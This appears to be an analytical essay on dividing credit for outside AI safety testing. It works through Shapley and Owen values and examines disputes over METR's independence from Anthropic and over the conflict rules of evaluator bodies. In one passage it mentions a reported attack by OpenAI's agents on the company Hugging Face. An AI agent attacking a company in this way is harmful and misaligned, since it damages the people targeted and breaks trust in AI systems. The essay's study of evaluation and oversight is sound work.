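| A | 0.10 |
| C and S | 0.60 |
| C and A | 0.35 |
| S and A | 0.30 |
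| All three | 0.72 |

The community and the state achieve much more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. This is plausible if the state has money and authority but struggles to recruit, while the community has willing specialists but little money. The 0.30 for the state and academics is the chance of a test without the community, as in the first calculation.

Each party's separate counterfactual share is what the group would lose if that party alone had been missing:

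- Community: 0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42
- State: 0.72 − 0.35 = 0.37
- Academics: 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12

These figures add up to 0.91. Each is correct for its own question, but if each party published its figure as its share of the achievement, the shares would add up to more than the whole achievement. This double counting happens because the community and the state each claim the part of the result that depended on both of them.

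The Shapley value divides the 0.72 so that the shares do add up. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it for games in which players gain by cooperating, and in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) he describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To calculate the community's share, we suppose that the parties join one at a time, record how much the chance of a test rises when the community joins, and average that rise over every possible order.

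| Order of joining | Chance before C joins | Chance after C joins | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, S, A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C, A, S | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| S, C, A | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| A, C, S | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| S, A, C | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| A, S, C | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The last column adds up to 1.94, and dividing by six gives the community a Shapley value of 0.323. The same steps give the state 0.273 and academics 0.123. The three values add up to 0.72, apart from rounding.

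The community's share falls from 0.42 to 0.323 because the Shapley value also averages in orders in which the community joins early and has less to build on. The academics' share barely changes because they add between 0.10 and 0.15 no matter when they join.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Effective altruists have argued for years about whether to use Shapley values to judge their own impact. Sempere (2019) argues for them in *Shapley values*, starting with examples in which counterfactual impact gives strange results. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. If both give to a project that needs all $2,000, it produces 15 units of good. If each gives to a separate $1,000 project instead, each project produces 10 units. A donor who wants the largest counterfactual impact prefers the shared project, because it would fail without her and she can claim all 15 units. If both donors reason this way,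 they produce 15 units instead of 20. Under the Shapley value, each donor would get credit for 7.5 units from the shared project or 10 from a separate one, so both would choose separate projects.

Counterfactual shares can also add up to too little. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero and neither gets any credit. Sempere points out that the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

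The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing. The fourth condition, which Sempere calls order indifference and mathematicians call additivity, is that each party's shares for two separate projects add up to its share for both together. Sempere also likes that nobody can gain credit by waiting. In the testing example, the community adds 0.20 if it goes first but 0.45 if it joins straight after the state. If credit depended on the order of joining, a community that could choose when to join would let the state go first and claim the larger figure.

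The method also suggests how to credit staff whom a tester could have replaced. In one of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a post worth 100 units and three equally good applicants with nothing else to do. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero and the organisation's is 100, but the Shapley value is 75 for the organisation and 8.33 for each applicant. By the same reasoning, a government that created an easily filled post at its institute would get most of the credit for it. The community's share would be larger if few people outside it were willing to take the job.

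Manheim (2023) went further in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, arguing that counterfactual thinking makes effective altruists worse partners. One example was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had modelled whether its grants would lead other funders to give less. Manheim thought a movement with widely shared goals should care about the total good done, whoever pays for it. By that reasoning, a safety funder should not avoid funding a useful test merely because a government might otherwise pay for it.

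Several readers replied that a rule for sharing credit is a poor guide to spending money. Toby Crisford pointed to an earlier objection by the philosopher Toby Ord about cases where other people have already made their decisions. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the shared project, Alice can produce 15 units by joining him or 10 by going elsewhere. She should join him, but comparing her Shapley share of 7.5 units with the 10 would lead her to go elsewhere.

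Defenders of the Shapley value reply that Bob's payment is now a fixed part of Alice's situation, so she is the only player left, and with one player the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact. This meets the objection, but it also means that Alice needs to know the difference her own money would make.

In another example from Crisford, three groups have yet to decide whether to try to solve a problem. Each attempt costs 2 units and has a 50 per cent chance of success, and a solution is worth 8 units however many groups find it. The expected gain after costs is 2 units if one or two groups try, but only 1 unit if all three do. Yet each group has a Shapley value of one third of a unit, so all three would try if they took a positive value as a reason to act. Vasco Grilo replied that a positive value only means trying is better than doing nothing, and that each group should compare it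 with its other options. Crisford thought the groups would do better to talk to each other and agree who should try.

Michael St. Jules drew the distinction most clearly in the same discussion when he said that Shapley values can assign credit after the event but do not help a donor decide what to fund. Manheim conceded that they were the wrong tool for that and edited the post. He still thought that telling people to model counterfactuals better failed to address the problem of how to cooperate. That part of his argument still holds, because a funder's choices this year may change what governments and other donors do next year, so those others' decisions are seldom as fixed as Bob's.

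For a single grant, the critics are right. Suppose a donor's money would raise the chance that a capable tester exists from 0.90 to 0.92. The chance of a test would then rise from 0.72 to 0.736, and the chance of adoption would rise by about 0.0013, which is the figure to compare with the effect of other uses of the money. The community's 0.42 and its Shapley value of 0.323 measure everything it has done so far, not the value of the next grant.

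### How much the Shapley value requires an estimator to know

The philosophers Côté and Steuwer (2022) raise a more practical difficulty in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, though they accept that the Shapley value is the right idea when benefits come in lumps. For example, two farmers can move a heavy rock together, but neither can move it alone. Whoever arrives second seems to contribute everything, although both were equally necessary. The Shapley value averages over the two orders of arrival, so each farmer gets half the credit.

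This works because everyone knows that the rock takes exactly two people. Côté and Steuwer argue that when people try to change a social norm, nobody knows in advance how many have to change before the rest follow. Foot-binding in China lasted about a thousand years and then ended within a generation, once a large enough minority had given it up. Before that point, each family that stopped seemed to achieve very little. An evaluator who doesn't know the tipping point can't work out what different groups of supporters would have achieved, and so can't calculate their Shapley values.

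A testing norm may have a tipping point of the same kind. A company that doesn't publish dangerous-capability results attracts no attention when few developers do, but its silence may look like an admission of a problem once most of its competitors publish theirs. The same outside test could then have almost no effect in one year and a large effect in another, and a fixed 0.1 chance of adoption would describe neither year well.

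Even without tipping points, the Shapley value takes more guesses to calculate than the counterfactual share. An estimator needs only two numbers, 0.72 and 0.30, to find the community's counterfactual share, but she needs all seven in the table to find its Shapley value, including the chance that academics would have run a test with no help from anyone. With ten parties, she would need 1,023 numbers for the Shapley value.

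The results are sensitive to those guesses. If 0.72 is right but each of the other six figures could be off by 0.10 in either direction, the community's Shapley value could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.46. Its counterfactual share, which depends on only one of the six, could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.52. The six errors are unlikely to all push the Shapley value in the same direction, but 0.323 is still far more precise than the inputs justify.

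### How the grouping of players changes the shares

An estimator also has to decide who counts as one player. Sempere shows how much this can matter with an invented vaccination campaign, in which a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one player, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. Counting the government as ten agencies, all of them necessary, lowers the charity's value to about 45,000 for the same actions.

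The same thing happens with outside testing. Suppose the community consists of a funder and a team of testers, each useless without the other. Listing them as two players raises their combined Shapley value from 0.323 to 0.36. Splitting the state into two equally necessary agencies instead lowers the community's value to 0.288. A party could therefore gain credit by presenting itself as several organisations.

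The Owen value, which dates from 1977, extends the Shapley value to players in groups. The estimator first assigns each player to exactly one group, which *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) calls a union. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains the calculation in two steps. The groups divide the total among themselves as if each were a single player, and then each group divides its share among its members.

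If the community funds most of the academics' benchmarks, it makes sense to group the two. As a pair, they add 0.35 if they join before the state and 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57 if they join after it. The average is 0.46, which leaves 0.26 for the state. To divide the 0.46, the estimator averages the amount the community adds in the four orders where it and the academics join one directly after the other. Those amounts are 0.20, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.42, so the community gets 0.33 and the academics get the remaining 0.13.

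| Grouping | Community | State | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley value) | 0.323 | 0.273 | 0.123 |
| Community with academics | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| State with academics | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Community with state | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

In this example, the choice of groups changes the community's share by only 0.02. The Owen value is more useful for stopping parties from gaining credit by splitting into more organisations. If the funder and the team of testers form one group, they get 0.323 between them however many organisations they register. But the estimator still has to justify the groups, and real ties support more than one grouping. Open Philanthropy's grant for Cybench is a reason to group Stanford's researchers with the community, while CAISI's work with universities is a reason to group academics with the state.

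Someone who has moved between the groups, such as a researcher who left a safety organisation for UK AISI, can be counted in the community or the state, but not both. If she is counted in the community, the figure for the state alone has to describe UK AISI without her. Otherwise her work is counted twice, and a method whose shares always add up to the total will not correct the error.

### Choosing a measure

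*Shapley values an introductory example* notes that no way of assigning credit is mathematically correct. Each of these measures suits a particular question, and much of the disagreement comes from using the wrong one for the question.

| Question | Measure | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is the developer to adopt testing because of the community? | Total effect by both routes | 0.0484 |
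| How much more likely would outside tests alone make it? | Natural indirect effect | 0.0336 |
| How much less likely would an outside test be without the community? | Counterfactual share | 0.42 |
| How should several parties divide the credit for the chance of a test? | Shapley value, or Owen value if the parties form groups | 0.323 |
| What would one more grant achieve? | Marginal effect of that grant on adoption | 0.0013 |

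The natural indirect effect is the main measure of the community's influence on developers it has few ties with. The Shapley value is useful when a government, a university and a safety funder want to divide the credit for a shared success so that their shares don't add up to more than 100%.

Multiplying the community's Shapley value by 0.08 puts it on the same scale as adoption and gives 0.026. It would be a mistake to add this to the direct effect of 0.0155 and present the sum as the difference the community made, because 0.026 is a negotiated share of what three parties achieved, while 0.0155 is a comparison between two worlds.

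## Reporting credit when the same ties raise doubts about independence

Holden Karnofsky advised ARC Evals, the project that became METR, in 2023. Someone estimating the safety community's influence would count this as evidence that the community shaped METR's later tests of DeepSeek's models. Gyges (2026) uses the same history in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* to argue that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account, because Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The facts are right in both cases, but the two arguments treat the tie as evidence of different things.

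Critics tend to accuse the testers both of depending on AI companies and of belonging to effective altruism. If METR took nothing from any company, the first charge would fail, but the community could still claim credit for METR's existence. If METR answers the second charge by pointing to the general charities that paid for much of its recent work, however, effective altruists can claim less credit for the DeepSeek reports.

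### The attacks on testers' ties

In 2024, shortly before Paul Christiano was appointed to the US AI Safety Institute, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the appointment. The story, which relied on at least two anonymous sources, said employees feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that he had been rushed through the hiring process.

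Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that President Biden's executive order had asked the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". But he understood why scientists accustomed to methodical measurement were uneasy about evaluating hypothetical risks.

VentureBeat reported threats to resign but no resignations, and readers can't check how many people made the threats. If the account is right, it is weak evidence that the appointment mattered, since few people would threaten to quit over a colleague they expected to change nothing. Kaushik's defence of Christiano suggests the appointment mattered less, because if the president's order had already set the institute's tasks, somebody would have had to do them whoever got the job.

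The dispute grew much louder in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access that employees have. Bass (2026), in a post on X, wrote that the foundation Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and funded much of the network around METR, and concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". Barrabi (2026), in *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, a New York Post article, traced METR's roots to leading effective altruists. Foundation for Freedom Online (2026), in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, compared evaluators to the people who had policed disinformation on social media, and called them a "partisan class". Its evidence included political opinions it attributed to METR's chief executive, as well as METR's work with RAND, which it said gets more than half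 its funding from the US government.

Gyges made a more careful case. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside. METR refuses the companies' cash but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also reported that METR had received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, and suspected that the money had always been meant for METR, but admitted that this couldn't be proved. Gyges also objected that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, though neither of these objections concerns ties.

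Bak-Coleman published his map of the evaluators' ties in late November. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He is concerned more with this structure, and whether the public could trust it, than with anyone's intentions. He asks how readers would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

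Five days later, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group whose members he had mapped. The rules cover an evaluator's current employment at the company under evaluation or a direct competitor, but not whether she has just left such a company or hopes to join one. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with the company about a job, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about current employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR had apparently told readers about the talks although the checklist did not require it.

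### How good METR's answers are

METR's best-known answer is that it accepts no funding from AI companies. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it tries to remove conflicts and discloses in its reports any that remain. METR asks staff to write down every potential conflict in full and then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read it all would trust the assessment materially less. This is stricter than a ban on company money, because a friendship or a job offer can also fail the test. But METR's own staff judge how the outsider would react, and Barnes, METR's founder, has said that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

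Others defend the ties as unavoidable. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face is married to Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. Transformer also called a tight social network unsurprising in a field that worked almost alone for nearly a decade.

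The ties exist because experts are scarce, but that doesn't show the ties are harmless. The scarcity does strengthen the community's claim to credit, because these experts are hard to replace.

METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its rules are, because it has published two findings that a tester under Anthropic's control would have been unlikely to publish. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, which was awkward for the company because its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's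 early warning threshold.

A tester with no ties might still have been harsher. Readers can't easily judge whether that's so, because Anthropic had a say over what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) noted that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

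### Ties to a developer's competitors

DeepSeek had no right to redact or veto METR's 2025 reports on its models, so outside tests avoid the problem that worries METR's critics most. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company it evaluates and does not depend on it financially or operationally, and METR's work on DeepSeek easily meets that definition. The problem with outside tests is the evaluator's ties to the developer's competitors. A DeepSeek engineer would be more likely to object that METR gets free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with DeepSeek.

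Bak-Coleman cites a rule of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology under which a panel member's tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a competing product. A member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. The AI Evaluator Forum requires evaluators to disclose any shares a competitor holds in them but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.

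Because the model's weights are open, anyone who suspects that METR was unfair to DeepSeek can test the same model. METR keeps most of its tasks secret, though, so a doubter can check the general conclusion more easily than the exact time horizon.

### What a tie can prove

A tie shows that somebody had an opportunity to influence a test. To assign credit or blame, an estimator also has to show that they used the opportunity, that this changed how the test came out, and that the change was an improvement or a harm. Bass concluded from a foundation's Anthropic stock that METR was dependent on Anthropic, without naming a finding that METR had changed. A safety funder who claims credit for CAISI's test of Kimi K3 because Christiano once worked at the agency skips the same steps.

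Applying the same rule to the opposite conclusion can expose this mistake. Someone who thinks a founder's background proves that effective altruism controls METR should also give effective altruism full credit for METR's three reports on DeepSeek and Qwen. A member of the community who claims credit for those reports but says the same background could not have biased them is just as inconsistent.

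Trust is an exception, because a tie can make readers doubt a result even if it had no effect on the test, and that loss of trust is a real harm. Bak-Coleman can therefore argue that the evaluators have a legitimacy problem without finding an altered result, though he would need one to argue that a particular finding is wrong.

### Counting the costs as well as the benefits

Anyone who credits the community with a test should also count the drawbacks of the community's involvement, and compare both with what would have happened without it.

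Close ties may narrow the choice of what to test. Transformer warns that when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, they may mistake groupthink for truth and let a few ideas dominate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticises METR's choice of tasks, pointing out that about 34 per cent of those in HCAST, a collection METR draws on to measure time horizons, have public solutions, as METR acknowledges. Models may have seen those solutions in training.

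Testers outside the community can also run narrow tests. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Cisco's test of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 covered only jailbreaks. The community's involvement was therefore a drawback only to the extent that its tests were narrower than the ones that would have replaced them.

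Outside tests may also give developers an excuse not to run their own. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a safety community member at the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. If METR and two governments test DeepSeek's models for free, DeepSeek has less reason to pay for the same work. That would count against the community in an estimate of how far developers have adopted testing, though how often it happens is unknown.

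Developers may also dismiss a finding because of who produced it, though the tie they object to will vary. An American conservative might distrust effective altruism, while a Chinese company might care more about RAND's government funding. Even so, a test involving the community might be more believable in China than a report from CAISI, because the commerce secretary presented CAISI's DeepSeek results as proof of American dominance.

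The made-up example from the previous section can show how much dismissal matters. There the community raised the chance of an outside test from 0.30 to 0.72, each test led the developer to adopt testing with probability 0.1, and the indirect effect was 0.034. Suppose that the community's reputation lowers the 0.1 to 0.08 for every test in the world where the community exists. The indirect effect becomes

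0.8 × (0.72 × 0.08 − 0.30 × 0.1) = 0.022

which is about a third smaller. If the probability fell below about 0.042, the effect would be negative: the community would have produced more tests but less adoption.

### Who does the accounting

Most of the people who know enough to estimate the community's influence have a reason to overstate it. Funders want to show that their grants worked, alumni want to believe that their careers mattered, and testers that need donors and recruits have a similar motive. METR tells job applicants that it helped propose frontier safety policies, which most major AI developers have now adopted. An applicant could easily conclude that METR caused the adoption, but the statement can be true even if METR didn't cause it. METR tells donors that its research on time horizons is "now central to forecasts" of when AI will transform the world.

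METR's people tend to claim less when the subject is oversight. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, and describes its work on them as informal pilots. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who is on METR's technical staff but was writing for herself, worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" had got ahead of the science. These modest claims may simply be accurate, but they also protect a tester from blame if a model it examined later causes harm, and from the charge that it is trying to run the industry.

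Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to judge how independent a test was. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which apply to its funding and relationships with AI companies as well as to technical information. The public record may therefore omit some ties, along with evidence that a known tie had no effect.

Critics work mostly from a record of jobs, grants and marriages, with few accounts of how anyone made a decision. It is therefore easy to assume that a tie gives one party control over the other. The publication Transformer is a counterexample. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, as it disclosed in its article on the field's insularity, yet it has published sharp criticism of both the field and METR's best-known graph.

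### A standard for reporting credit

A neutral estimator would be hard to find, so asking every estimator for the same information is more practical. The standard proposed below applies to claims of capture as well as claims of credit.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The test, finding or change in a developer's practice that the claim is about |
| Boundary | Who counts as the safety community, narrowly or broadly |
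| Date | When the ties existed and when the outcome happened |
| Rival origins | What else could have produced the outcome, such as national-security demand |
| Range | A low and a high figure, with the reasons for each |
| Credit or marginal effect | Whether the figure divides up past work or predicts what one more grant, or one tie fewer, would change |
| Author's ties | Money, jobs and close relationships that link the author to the community, its critics, or the developers and their competitors |

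Several organisations already do parts of this well. Epoch AI's *Our funding* gives the purpose of some grants, such as $2.74 million in March 2026 for a tracker of data centres. Readers can then connect the money to a particular piece of work, which they can't do with METR's list of donors.

The scientific journal *PNAS* treats an author's interest as relevant if it fell within the 48 months before submission. That is a sensible minimum here too, along with any job the author is currently seeking. The disclosure can be very short. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* opens by disclosing that the columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* goes further and bars reporters with a significant conflict, such as a spouse at an AI company, from covering that company directly.

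### Two claims rewritten

A safety funder might write: "Our community made the US government's tests of Chinese AI possible." The sentence is invented, but it resembles claims that rest on nothing more than a grant or a former colleague. This version meets the standard, with an invented author and the earlier judgments about hacking tests:

In December 2025, CAISI published hacking results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Open Philanthropy, which is part of the safety community under the narrow definition, had helped to pay for both benchmarks that CAISI used. The government had its own security reasons for testing Chinese models and could probably have found or built other benchmarks. I estimate that between 0 and 25 per cent of the hacking tests of such models up to the end of 2026 would be missing without the community. The share would be near 0 if the benchmarks could have been replaced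 quickly, and near 25 per cent if the 2025 results depended on them. Another grant today might achieve much less than the earlier funding did, because CAISI had stopped reporting new results on either benchmark by May 2026. Open Philanthropy funded my research until 2024.

The funder's version could apply to any test CAISI has run on a Chinese model, while the new version covers only one type of test. A reader who thinks 25 per cent is too high can also see which assumption to dispute.

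Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll needs more repair, because METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The facts he and Gyges collected support a narrower statement, again with an invented author:

In September 2026, METR accepted no money from AI companies but used Anthropic's models for free. According to Gyges, it had also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders had invested in Anthropic. METR, Anthropic and these funders are separate organisations, but all have links to effective altruism. The ties gave METR reasons to avoid harming Anthropic. Their effect on its published conclusions could range from none to a noticeably softer tone. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are consistent with no effect, but outsiders can't see enough to rule out a softer tone. A favourable finding might also be correct. These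 doubts concern all the ties together, and giving up the free models alone might change nothing. I own no shares in AI companies and have never worked for one.

This version also shows what evidence would change the estimate. A draft showing that METR had weakened a conclusion after Anthropic complained would rule out the low end. The closest case on record is the October review, in which Jurkovic and colleagues reported making minor changes, mostly to the wording, after feedback from Anthropic, without altering any conclusion.
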